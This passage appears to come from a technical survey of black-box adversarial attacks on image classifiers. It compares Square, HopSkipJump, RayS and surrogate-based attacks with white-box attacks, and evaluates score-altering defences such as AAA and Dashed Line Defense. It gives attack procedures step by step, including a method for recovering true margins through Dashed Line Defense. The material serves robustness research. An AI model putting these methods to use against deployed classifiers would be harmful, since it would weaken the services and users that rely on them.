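In tests by Croce and Hein, several CIFAR-10 networks lost little accuracy under Square, a query-only attack, but almost all of it under gradient-based attacks. The l∞ budget was 0.02 for the Pang ensemble and 8/255 for the others.

| Network | Clean | Best white-box attack | Square | Gap (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 93.79% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 70.9 | 24% |
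| Mustafa | 89.16% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 33.2 | 62% |
| Pang ensemble | 93.44% | 0.01% | 88.55% | 88.5 | 5% |
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 7.19% | 73.12% | 65.9 | 23% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 11.69% | 79.32% | 67.6 | 15% |

Croce and Hein attacked 25 non-random CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Chan's network had the highest accuracy under Square, a query-only attack, but the second lowest under AutoAttack. An evaluator limited to queries would have ranked it above Carmon's network, which had 59.5% accuracy under the best white-box attack.

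Square also ranked the robustness of two versions of Pang's ensemble in the wrong order. The second version, presumably the adversarially trained one because its clean accuracy is lower, kept 29.52% accuracy under Square and 1.74% under the white-box attack. It looked far weaker than the first version under Square but was slightly more robust under the white-box attack.

Croce and Hein do not explain why Square fails on the Chan and Mustafa networks. Chan's group regularised their network's input gradients, and Mustafa's group constrained their network's hidden layers. Neither design hides the gradient, since even APGD on the cross-entropy lowers accuracy to 2.06% and 8.16%, respectively. Perhaps the effective perturbations have finer detail than Square can produce on AutoAttack's schedule. Running the original schedule, which uses smaller squares, would test this.

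More is known about the JEM networks, which process each image with some randomness before classifying it. Croce and Hein ran their attacks on JEM-0, where the randomness has little effect, and reused the images on JEM-10. The 79.32% therefore measures how well the images Square made for JEM-0 work on JEM-10, not how well Square would do if run directly on JEM-10. Most of the failure already occurred on JEM-0.

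A likely cause is that Square stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, leaving it barely across the decision boundary. A small random change can then restore the correct label. Croce and Hein give this explanation for FAB, which also stops near the boundary and left JEM-0 with 66.48% accuracy. APGD on the cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake, so random changes are less likely to restore the correct label.

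### Random noise on inputs and features

Other defences aim to disrupt query-only attacks, which assume that each answer is for exactly the image submitted. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) break this assumption by adding a little fresh noise to every query.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse the same idea. The attacker submits an image $x$ and a slightly changed copy $x+\mu u$. The defender adds separate random noise of size $\nu$ to each, so the attacker sees

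$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - f(x+\nu v_2)$$

where $f$ is the margin and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent normal draws. Part of this difference comes from the attacker's change $u$ and part from the defender's noise, and the attacker cannot separate them.

Suppose a new square lowers the margin by 0.02, and noise shifts each reading by about 0.1 (both numbers are invented). With one reading of each image, the attacker makes the right decision only 56% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, the attacker must average about 82 readings of each image, so a budget of 5,000 queries would cover only about 60 images. In general, averaging $M$ readings divides the noise by $\sqrt{M}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many queries.

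Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows with $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$, where $\nu$ is the size of the noise and $\mu$ is the size of the attacker's probe. Noise as large as the probe raises the bound about sixfold, and noise five times as large raises it 65-fold. But an upper bound does not prove that an attacker needs that many queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) makes this objection and adds that the smoothness assumptions are too strict for real networks.

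The attacker can also use larger probes. When the probe and the noise both had size 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed. But larger probes estimate the slope less accurately. On ImageNet, increasing the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for the bandit attack.

The defender also faces a trade-off, because noise causes errors on ordinary images. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) instead add random noise to the network's hidden features, at the output of a chosen layer. They choose where to add the noise using the gradient of the attacker's objective, and report little loss of accuracy without retraining.

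Noise can also make an adversarially trained network look more robust. Qin and colleagues report that it raised such a network's accuracy under the Square attack by up to 23.1%. The weights didn't change, and a white-box attacker can average out the noise, so much of this gain probably widens the gap between query-only and white-box attacks rather than making the network more robust.

Averaging over a model's randomness takes much less computation with gradients than with queries. Croce and Hein attacked a randomised ensemble from Wang's group that had 82.39% clean accuracy. They averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and 20 forward passes for each of Square's decisions. APGD lowered accuracy to 48.81% with about 2,000 gradient computations, while Square used about 20,000 queries over 1,000 iterations and lowered it only to 78.61%.

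### Altered output scores

Instead of adding noise, a defender can change the scores in a planned way. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, exploit the rule that most score-based searches follow, which is to keep a change only if the margin falls. Their defence, AAA, processes each answer as follows:

1. Compute the margin between the two highest logits.
2. Find which interval the margin falls in, with boundaries at 0, 6, 12 and so on.
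3. Set a false margin by reflecting the true one about the middle of its interval.
4. Adjust the logits until they give roughly this false margin and a well-calibrated confidence.

The model outputs a margin of 1 when the true margin is 5, and a margin of 2 when the true margin is 4. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the output margin rise and undoes the change. The predicted class stays the same, so ordinary users lose no accuracy.

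Chen and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with Square, using 2,500 queries and a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | After Square |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.09% |
| Undefended, with input noise | 91.05% | 49.15% |
| Undefended, with AAA | 94.84% | 80.59% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.02% | 67.44% |
| Adversarially trained, with AAA | 87.02% | 80.13% |

With AAA in place, results from Square no longer distinguish an undefended network from an adversarially trained one, though white-box results still do because AAA leaves the decision boundary almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues state that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness or stop label-only attacks, and that it would undesirably raise a model's AutoAttack score.

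Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. With 100 queries, Square left accuracy at 81.36%, but a reversed version, which kept changes that raised the margin, left it at 57.31%. The researchers then replaced the reflection with a sine curve, so that the reported margin rises in some places and falls in others. This raised accuracy under the reversed attack to 76.41%.

Fu and colleagues also defeated the sine version of AAA. Their attack lowers the reported margin until 23 attempts in a row have failed, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. It doesn't need to repeat any queries. On an ImageNet RegNet-Y with a limit of 2,500 queries, it reduced accuracy from 61.7% under ordinary Square to 41.5%. On the original version of AAA, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 17.5%.

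### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed a replacement that misleads attackers in both directions. Dashed Line Defense also divides the margin into intervals of length 6, but cuts each one into strips 0.12 wide and alternates between two formulas from strip to strip. For a true margin $m$ between 0 and 6, the reported margin is either

$$1.8 + 0.7m \quad\text{or}\quad 1.8 - 0.3m$$

As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls under the first formula but rises under the second. A true margin of 5.1 is reported as 5.37, and a true margin of 5.0 as 0.30. An attacker who moves from 5.1 to 5.0 sees the reported margin drop sharply and keeps the change. Every smaller positive margin is then reported as more than 0.30, so the search is stuck unless a single change fools the model.

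The tests used three undefended ImageNet models and 1,000 correctly classified images, with an l∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table gives the accuracy of one model, WideResNet-50, under four versions of the Square attack. "Explore" accepts an apparently worse change half the time. "Annealing" also accepts such changes, but less often as the run goes on.

| Version of Square | No defence | Input noise (0.02) | AAA, original | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
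|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Explore | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues treat the 60.9% that annealing leaves as the defence's worst case, but annealing leaves 58.1% even without the defence. It is therefore a poor attack on any model, and withstanding it is weak evidence that a defence works. On the other two models, annealing leaves 66.3% and 81.4% with the defence and 61.5% and 78.0% without it.

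They also prove that ordinary search almost always fails against a version that picks one of the two formulas at random, even with unlimited queries, if the margin starts at 6 or more and changes little at each step. If each step moved the margin by less than 0.5, the chance of success would be at most 1 in 2,048. In the experiment, Square succeeded on almost 30% of images against this version, so the assumptions must fail on many of them.

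An attacker can defeat the random version by resubmitting an image until both possible answers have appeared, then using the larger one, which always falls when the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues say this takes five queries per image, but with two equally likely answers the average is three. They recommend the fixed version because it always gives the same answer for the same image.

The fixed version has a weakness that none of the four attacks exploits. The reported margin is always above 1.8 under the first formula and below 1.8 under the second, so an attacker who knows the constants can tell which formula applied and solve for the true margin. For example, a reported margin of 0.30 corresponds to a true margin of $(1.8-0.30)/0.3 = 5.0$, and 5.23 corresponds to $(5.23-1.8)/0.7 = 4.9$. The attacker doesn't need to repeat queries, and Square would then do as well as on the undefended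 network, where it left 1.6%. An attacker who did not know the constants would have to estimate them, but only once for each service.

The experiments include no adversarially trained model and no white-box attack. But the defence never changes a label, so it cannot remove any adversarial examples from the underlying network.

### The gradient-confusion defence

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, alter the scores using the network's own gradients. For each query, their defence does the following:

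1. Compute the probabilities and the gradients of the logits with respect to the image.
2. Work out how the reported margin would have to change with the logits for an attacker to move in the wrong direction.
3. Search for nearby probabilities that come as close as possible to producing that change.
4. Rescale them to sum to one and, if the top class has changed, restore it.

The search in step 3 may change the probabilities by at most 0.5, summed over all classes. After the remaining steps, the average change on 1,000 ImageNet images was 0.58, about twice that of AAA. The defence adds about 15% to the running time.

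Javeri and colleagues attacked undefended models with at most 1,000 queries per image, on 1,000 images per dataset. At an l∞ budget of 0.05, the defence reduced the Square attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 97.90% to 33.83% on an ImageNet ViT-B/16. AAA, another defence, did worse on the ResNet-18 (43.41%) but better on the ViT-B/16 (26.74%). SignHunter's success rate on the ResNet-18 fell from 98.97% to 14.53%.

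Successful Square runs on the defended ResNet-18 took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. The attack therefore seems to either succeed almost at once or get stuck, rather than slow down. Over 100 Square steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the exposed gradient direction differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. A small step along a direction 28 degrees off still achieves 88% of the ideal reduction in the margin, which suggests that the defence also does more than turn the gradient.

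In the adaptive tests, which used the ViT-B/16, Square had a success rate of 24.04% when it averaged ten answers per image, and Pendulum, an attack that reverses direction when progress stalls, reached 30.12%. Both did worse than ordinary Square, which reached 33.83% on the same model. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence gives the same answer every time, so the repeats only used up queries. These tests therefore do not show how the defence would fare against an attack designed for it. But on AAA, Pendulum raised the success rate from 26.74% to 40.53%.

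Javeri and colleagues did not combine their defence with adversarial training or run a white-box attack. Their defence, like Dashed Line Defense, leaves every label unchanged, so an attacker who has the weights can ignore the altered scores and run PGD on the original network.

### Noise only on low-confidence inputs

*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to use noise without losing much clean accuracy. The model first classifies the image normally. If its highest probability is above a threshold, it returns that answer. Otherwise it alters the image by adding noise, cropping or compressing, and classifies the result.

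The model classifies most ordinary images confidently, so the defence adds no noise. But label-only attacks keep triggering the defence because they search along the decision boundary, where the two leading classes are equally likely and neither can have a probability above one half. The protection is less certain against score-based attacks, which can make progress while the model is still confident.

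Zimmer and colleagues tested two label-only attacks on 100 images per dataset, with 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 40,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, applying strong noise to every image gave 65% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy. Applying slightly weaker noise only when confidence was below 0.8 gave 94% clean accuracy and 59% robust accuracy.

Whether this defence beats adversarial training depends on the attack. At about 91% clean accuracy, the selective defence with compression kept 84% accuracy under SurFree, an attack that follows the shape of the decision boundary, while an adversarially trained model kept 76%. Under PopSkipJump, an attack built for randomised classifiers, the selective defence with cropping kept 43% and the adversarially trained model kept 83%.

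Some of the results mainly reflect weak attacks. On CIFAR-100, with the mildest compression, robust accuracy under SurFree was 47%, 90%, 51% and 94% at four successive thresholds. Sampling error on 100 images is about five points, too small to explain these swings. On ImageNet, an evaluator relying on PopSkipJump would have called an undefended network robust. With the defence switched off, accuracy under the attack was still 97%, even though the l2 budget of 21 was seven times the budget in Croce and Hein's ImageNet tests.

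Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that most randomised defences fail against white-box attacks. The confidence threshold is another weakness, because PGD can push an image so far into a wrong class that the model becomes confident again and the defence never switches on.

### Detecting suspicious query sequences

A service can also look for attacks in its record of past queries. Successive images in an attack resemble each other much more than ordinary users' images do, and the repeats used for averaging are identical. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which forces the defender to use substantial resources to store and compare a long history. Fu and colleagues note that detection in effect limits the number of queries, so attackers have to use each one efficiently. Detection can make an attack harder, but the model remains just as vulnerable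 to anyone who has its weights.

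## How much is lost when the attacker sees only the label?

On ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the best label-only attack comes within about 1.3 points of Square when both have 40,000 queries per image. On robust ImageNet models with 1,000 queries, a label-only attack succeeds at most about a quarter as often as Square.

Almost any change to an image moves the model's scores slightly, so a score-based attacker can tell whether the change helped. The label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to another. Around an image that a robust network classifies correctly, every small change leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and move it towards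 the original while keeping the label wrong.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate a direction from labels alone, by probing on both sides of the boundary. The untargeted attack works as follows:

1. Blend the original image with random noise, adding more noise until the model makes a mistake.
2. Run a binary search between this image and the original to find a misclassified point very close to the boundary.
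3. Query a batch of images at small random offsets from that point, and estimate which direction leads further into the misclassified region.
4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the new image.
5. Return to step 2, starting from the new image.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\phi_b - \bar\phi\right)u_b$$

Here $u_b$ is one of $B$ random directions of length 1. The label $\phi_b$ is +1 if the model misclassifies the image at that offset and −1 otherwise, and $\bar\phi$ is the average label in the batch. The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so very short probes would all return the same label. The attack therefore sets the probe length according to the precision of the search. Subtracting $\bar\phi$ reduces the noise when most probes fall on one side of the boundary.

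Losing the scores costs surprisingly little in this step. Each label gives only the sign of the slope along one probe, but it takes one query, while NES uses two queries per direction. From a point exactly on a smooth boundary, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{B}{B+\pi d/2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values. On a 32×32 image, 200 labels give a cosine of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for NES with the same number of queries. The larger cost comes from having to start far from the original and find the boundary again after every step. Under l∞, each binary search on a 32×32 image takes about 24 queries, and the batch grows from 100 probes in proportion to the square root of the step number. A budget of 5,000 queries pays for about 16 steps.

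Chen and colleagues prove that, under l2, a version of their attack with exact gradients converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the decision boundary at a right angle. That point may not be the closest one on the boundary, and the proof does not cover the version that uses only labels.

### Sign Flip

Sign Flip is simpler and is designed for l∞ budgets. As Djilani and colleagues describe it, the attack starts with a perturbation that already fools the model, then alternates between clipping it to a slightly smaller limit and flipping the signs of a few randomly chosen entries. It keeps a change only if the label is still wrong.

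Shrinking alone would stop at the boundary. Flipping signs moves the image elsewhere without changing the perturbation's l∞ size, and there may be room to shrink it again from there. A round can take as few as two queries, but the attack needs many rounds. If it starts with a perturbation of 0.5 and the budget is 4/255, it must shrink the perturbation about 32-fold. With 1,000 queries it gets at most 500 rounds, so every round must succeed and remove about 0.7% of the remaining perturbation.

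### RayS

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for the direction along which the first misclassified image is closest to the original. It considers only directions towards the corners of the l∞ box, so each direction is a list of plus and minus signs.

The attack flips signs in blocks, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones, as SignHunter does. After each flip, it queries the image that lies along the new direction at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the attack discards the flip after that single query. If the label is wrong, the boundary must be closer in the new direction, and the attack locates it by binary search.

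Suppose the shortest distance so far is 0.050 (the numbers are invented). The attack flips one block, queries at 0.050, gets the correct label and undoes the flip. It then flips the next block and gets a wrong label. Six more queries find the new distance to within 0.001, say 0.043, and the attack keeps later flips only if they shorten it further.

This check saves many queries, but it can miss a direction that enters a wrong class at a short distance and leaves it before 0.050. Chen and Gu prove that with enough queries the attack reaches a direction that no single sign flip improves, though flipping several signs together might still improve it.

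### The smallest perturbation or a fixed budget

PGD and Square search only among changes within ε and succeed if they find one that causes an error. The three label-only attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, and the evaluator then checks whether it is within ε. A single run can therefore give robust accuracy at every ε, but only if the paper reports more than an average distance. On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump's median l∞ distance after 1,000 queries was 0.023. From the median alone, a reader can tell only that the attack succeeds on more than half the images at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031). The paper's success curve shows a rate of around 70%.

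Under a fixed budget, slightly overestimating the distance can also make an attack fail. Suppose an attack always finds perturbations 20% larger than the smallest possible. With a budget of 0.031, it succeeds only on images whose smallest adversarial perturbation is below about 0.026. This hardly matters on an undefended network, where most of these perturbations are far smaller, but on a robust network many may be between 0.026 and 0.031. A label-only attack therefore looks closer to PGD when the two are compared by average distance than when they are compared by robust accuracy.

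Once a label-only attack has found an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, using more queries to shrink the perturbation doesn't change robust accuracy. An evaluator with a fixed ε can therefore stop there, as Chen and Gu did on undefended models. *BlackboxBench* excludes label-only attacks from its comparison of perturbation budgets because they start with perturbations outside any budget. It tracks the mean squared size of their perturbations instead.

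### Robust CIFAR-10 networks

Chen and Gu attacked five robust networks on 1,000 test images, with an l∞ budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries. The table gives the networks' accuracy after each attack. PGD used 100 steps.

| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Square | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
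| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Kim and Wang | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Zhang and Wang | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Zhang and Xu | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

On the first two networks, RayS achieves 91% and 93% of the accuracy drop that the better PGD attack causes, leaving gaps of 3.4 and 2.0 percentage points. With the same query limit, HopSkipJump achieves only 29% and 46% of that drop, so the choice of label-only attack matters far more here than whether the attacker sees labels or scores.

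The results on the adversarially trained network also show that distances can be misleading. HopSkipJump's average distance to the boundary was 0.060, about 60% larger than RayS's 0.038, but HopSkipJump removed less than a third as much accuracy.

These PGD attacks are weaker references than targeted APGD. Croce and Hein's targeted APGD lowered the accuracy of a TRADES network to 53.10% at the same ε. If Chen and Gu used the same weights, RayS's recovered share falls to about 87% when measured against targeted APGD.

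SignHunter reduced accuracy to 50.9% on the adversarially trained network and 56.1% on TRADES, within two points of Square on both. The six-point difference between the two attacks in the earlier CIFAR-10 results therefore seems not to persist when both have 40,000 queries.

### Where labels beat gradients

On the last three networks, RayS lowers accuracy much further than Square or either version of PGD. Chen and Gu attribute this to the losses the other attacks use. A network can give the correct class the same probability on two images but give one of them a much more probable second class. The cross-entropy is then the same for both images, even though one is closer to being misclassified. The distance to the decision boundary measures that closeness directly. They argue that the margin loss can also be a poor measure of it, which would explain why Square falls short of RayS.

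Croce and Hein's targeted APGD, which makes better use of gradients, left these three networks with accuracies 7 to 9 points below RayS's at almost the same ε. RayS therefore recovers roughly 82% to 88% of targeted APGD's effect. It appeared to beat white-box attacks because, as in the earlier cases, they used a poorly chosen loss, but it did show without any gradients that the networks' reported robustness was inflated.

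HopSkipJump succeeded more convincingly on an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 50,000 queries, it succeeded on 11.0% of images, while an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD succeeded on 7.4%. HopSkipJump lowered the network's accuracy to 87.58%, about as low as the best white-box result on the group's public MNIST network, 88.13%. Gradient attacks struggle on that network, so HopSkipJump's success there does not generalize to CIFAR-10, where it fell far behind PGD.

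Label-only attacks also avoid problems with saturated scores. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, can leave a model with gradients too small to use. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 86% of images against a distilled MNIST network, and with 50,000 it succeeded on 99%.

### Robust ImageNet models

Label-only attacks do much worse in *RobustBlack*, where Djilani and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image and perturbations of up to 4/255. The table compares Sign Flip's success rate with those of Square and AutoAttack on the same models.

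| Model | Sign Flip success | Share of Square's success | Share of AutoAttack's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.60% | 22% | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 27% | 10% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 3.79% | 25% | 9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.63% | 18% | 6% |
| Swin-B | 1.28% | 15% | 5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.42% | 17% | 5% |
| Swin-L | 1.65% | 19% | 6% |

These low rates are partly due to Sign Flip's slow start, since its rate also stayed below 40% on an undefended ResNet-50. Square's first query already tests a perturbation within the budget, while Sign Flip may use all its queries before it finds one. The problem is worse on the larger robust models because the attack has to come closer to the smallest possible perturbation to succeed.

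*BlackboxBench* reports far better results for label-only attacks in targeted tests on adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with an l∞ budget of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries. Sign Flip and RayS succeeded on more than 70% of images, while three successors of HopSkipJump succeeded on around 40%. Two older attacks, which estimate how the distance to the decision boundary changes with direction, often failed on every image.

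The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with other results. On the robust ImageNet network that Croce and Hein attacked at 4/255, the best white-box attack succeeded on 56% of correctly classified images, with any wrong class counted as a success. The benchmark's attacks had a much harder task, because they had to reach a particular class from the middle of the model's ranking. They also had a perturbation budget almost twice as large, which would make success easier, but the benchmark reports no white-box result under the same conditions. The 70% figure therefore cannot be used to calculate how much of the white-box success rate label-only attacks recover. The ranking of the label-only attacks does agree with Chen and Gu's finding that sign-based searches suit l∞ best.

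### How far larger query budgets help

Label-only attacks improve most over the first few thousand queries. On the undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump's median l∞ perturbation fell from 0.023 after 1,000 queries to 0.008 after 5,000 and 0.005 after 20,000. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, the medians at the same query counts were 0.057, 0.017 and 0.007. The ImageNet median after 1,000 queries was still more than three times the 4/255 budget.

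The accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 networks under RayS levelled off after about 10,000 iterations. More queries are unlikely to close the remaining gap, because the search has probably settled on signs that it cannot improve by changing one block at a time. However, RayS left TRADES with 57.3% accuracy after up to 40,000 queries, while Square, which uses scores, left it with 59.4% after 5,000 in Croce and Hein's test. If the weights were the same, the additional queries more than made up for the missing scores.

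On ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues report that Sign Flip's success rate passed 20% on models with standard adversarial training when they doubled the queries and raised ε fourfold to 16/255. Most of that gain probably comes from the larger ε. A limit of 40,000 queries on CIFAR-10 allows about 13 queries per colour value, but a limit of 1,000 on ImageNet allows less than one query per hundred colour values. Matching the CIFAR-10 ratio would take about two million queries per image.

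## Can a surrogate model supply what queries cannot?

A surrogate model can supply some of what queries cannot, provided the surrogate is robust. Against the top-ranked ImageNet model in *RobustBlack*, an attack that combined robust surrogates with a few dozen queries succeeded more often than Square with 1,000 queries, but only about half as often as AutoAttack. Undefended surrogates were almost useless against the same model.

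An attacker with a surrogate is no longer query-only, because they can compute exact gradients on the surrogate and use them against the target. Results from surrogate attacks can still help explain the gap between query-only attacks and PGD. On an image with 150,528 colour values, a few thousand queries give only a rough estimate of the gradient's direction. A surrogate gives a complete direction without any queries, but it is the gradient direction of a different model. If that direction improves the attack, missing gradient information must account for part of the gap.

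### Plain transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on the surrogate and submits the resulting image to the target. Mądry and colleagues tested this in 2017 with seven-step PGD on several CIFAR-10 networks. Their main target was a wide, adversarially trained network with 87.3% clean accuracy.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Target's accuracy | Share of white-box damage |
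|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% | 100% |
| Robust copy, same architecture | 64.2% | 62% |
| Robust, narrower network | 72.1% | 41% |
| Undefended copy, same architecture | 86.0% | 3% |
| Undefended, narrower network | 86.4% | 2% |

The training method mattered far more than the architecture, including when the target was undefended. Perturbations from an undefended copy reduced an undefended wide network's accuracy from 95.2% to 0.0%, while those from a robust copy reduced it only to 79.7%.

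The robust copy achieved 62% of the white-box damage without any feedback from the target, but it shared the target's architecture, data and training method, and differed only in its random starting weights. Few real attackers would have such a close match. In the CIFAR-10 challenge, the query attack SignHunter lowered the secret network's accuracy about 16 points further than the best transfer entry did.

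A strong white-box attack does not always transfer well. When Mądry and colleagues ran 30 steps with a margin loss, the target's accuracy was 46.8% under a direct attack and 78.7% under an attack computed on the robust copy. The perturbations computed on the copy probably exploited details that the target did not share.

Later transfer attacks try to prevent this. One of the simplest, MI-FGSM, adds momentum to PGD:

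$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1}$$

Here $L$ is the surrogate's loss, and dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives every step equal weight. The image then moves along the sign of $g^{t+1}$. With $\mu = 1$, the setting in *RobustBlack*, $g^{t+1}$ is the sum of all the normalized gradients so far, which reduces the influence of a quirk of the surrogate at any one point.

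### BASES

Hybrid attacks use the target's answers to correct the surrogate's direction. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, introduced BASES, which attacks several surrogates at once and adjusts how much each one counts. For weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ that sum to one, it uses PGD to look for

$$\delta(w) = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_i(x+\delta, y)$$

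where $L_i$ is the loss of surrogate $i$. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Give all surrogates equal weight, compute the perturbation and query the target.
2. If the attack fails, choose one surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with its weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower.
3. Run PGD on the surrogates with each set, and query the target on both images.
4. Keep the set that did more damage, and repeat with another surrogate.

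With 20 surrogates, the attacker has to find 20 weights instead of 150,528 colour values. Cai and colleagues attacked three undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 16/255, aiming for one particular wrong class. They succeeded on 95.9% to 99.7% of images, with an average of two or three queries.

Updating the weights with the target's exact gradient instead of queries gave about the same results on 100 images. In such a small search space, queries work almost as well as gradients. The hard part is finding useful directions among the colour values, and the surrogates already supply those.

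The attack therefore depends on having suitable surrogates. In a label-only version, Cai and colleagues prepared a list of perturbations in advance and tried them in order. The perturbations fooled five of six undefended targets on almost every image, but fooled ViT-L/16, a transformer unlike most of the surrogates, on only 63% of images.

### TREMBA

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, use surrogates to learn a small space of promising perturbations. Their attack, TREMBA, has a training stage and a search stage:

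1. Train an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, $z$, and a decoder $D$ that turns $z$ into a perturbation. The training goal is for the perturbation to fool the surrogate.
2. For a new image, start from the encoder's $z$.
3. Add random noise to $z$ 20 times, decode each version, and query the target on the results.
4. Use NES to estimate how $z$ should change, update it, and repeat from step 3.

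The perturbation is $\varepsilon \tanh(D(z))$, which always stays within the l∞ budget. On ImageNet, $z$ has 1,568 entries. By the cosine formula for random directions, a gradient estimate from 100 directions has a cosine of about 0.24 with the true gradient in the space of $z$, compared with 0.03 in the space of colour values. However, the search can only find perturbations that the decoder can produce.

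Huang and Zhang tested TREMBA on two adversarially trained targets, using a robust surrogate for each. They limited l∞ perturbations to about 8/255 and queries to 50,000 per image.

| Attack | Uses a surrogate | Success, CIFAR-10 ResNeXt | Success, ImageNet ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | No | 32.17% | 29.72% |
| NES, started from a transferred PGD perturbation | Yes | 32.92% | 32.84% |
| P-RGF, guided by the surrogate's gradient | Yes | 22.37% | 32.51% |
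| AutoZOOM | No | 33.70% | 38.75% |
| TREMBA | Yes | 42.73% | 49.59% |

Starting from a transferred perturbation helped very little, and guiding the estimates with the surrogate's gradient made the attack worse on CIFAR-10. Huang and Zhang point out that a gradient describes the surrogate only near one point and can mislead the search.

AutoZOOM also searches a compressed space, but its autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct images, without a classifier. On ImageNet it achieved almost half of TREMBA's improvement over NES, so part of that improvement may come from searching a smaller space rather than from the surrogate. On CIFAR-10 it achieved only about a seventh of TREMBA's improvement.

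NES is also a weak baseline on robust networks. Parsimonious, which uses no surrogate, did far better on the Mądry network. Huang and Zhang compared TREMBA with Parsimonious only on undefended models, where TREMBA needed far fewer queries. They give no white-box result for the robust targets, so we don't know what share of a white-box attack's success TREMBA recovers.

### Robust and undefended surrogates

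Djilani and colleagues compared both kinds of surrogate on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. With undefended surrogates, each of their ten transfer attacks succeeded on fewer than 3% of images against the robust ResNet-50. Of the attacks they also ran against an undefended ResNet-50, all but one succeeded on more than 40% of images.

Attacks that used undefended surrogates still rarely succeeded when they could also query the target. Against the robust ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on 2.83% of images and TREMBA on 3.56%. BASES fell to 2.56% with four times as many PGD steps on the surrogates, and TREMBA rose only to 5.24% with four times as many search steps. TREMBA could make about 4,000 queries at its default settings, yet Square did far better with 1,000 queries and no surrogate. A poor surrogate can therefore be worse than none, because it limits the search to perturbations that don't work on the target.

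Djilani and colleagues then switched to robust surrogates. The single-surrogate attacks used a robust WideResNet-101-2, while BASES and TREMBA used both that model and a robust Swin-B. Each pair of numbers below is the success rate with undefended surrogates, followed by the rate with robust ones.

| Target | MI-FGSM (%) | BASES (%) | TREMBA (%) | Square (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
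| Undefended ResNet-50 | 51.62 → 15.96 | 81.08 → 17.94 | 89.56 → 67.54 | – | – |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 0.98 → 12.44 | 2.36 → 11.95 | 4.06 → 10.58 | 20.58 | 50.53 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.60 → 9.67 | 1.16 → 12.02 | 1.47 → 4.94 | 8.56 | 25.95 |
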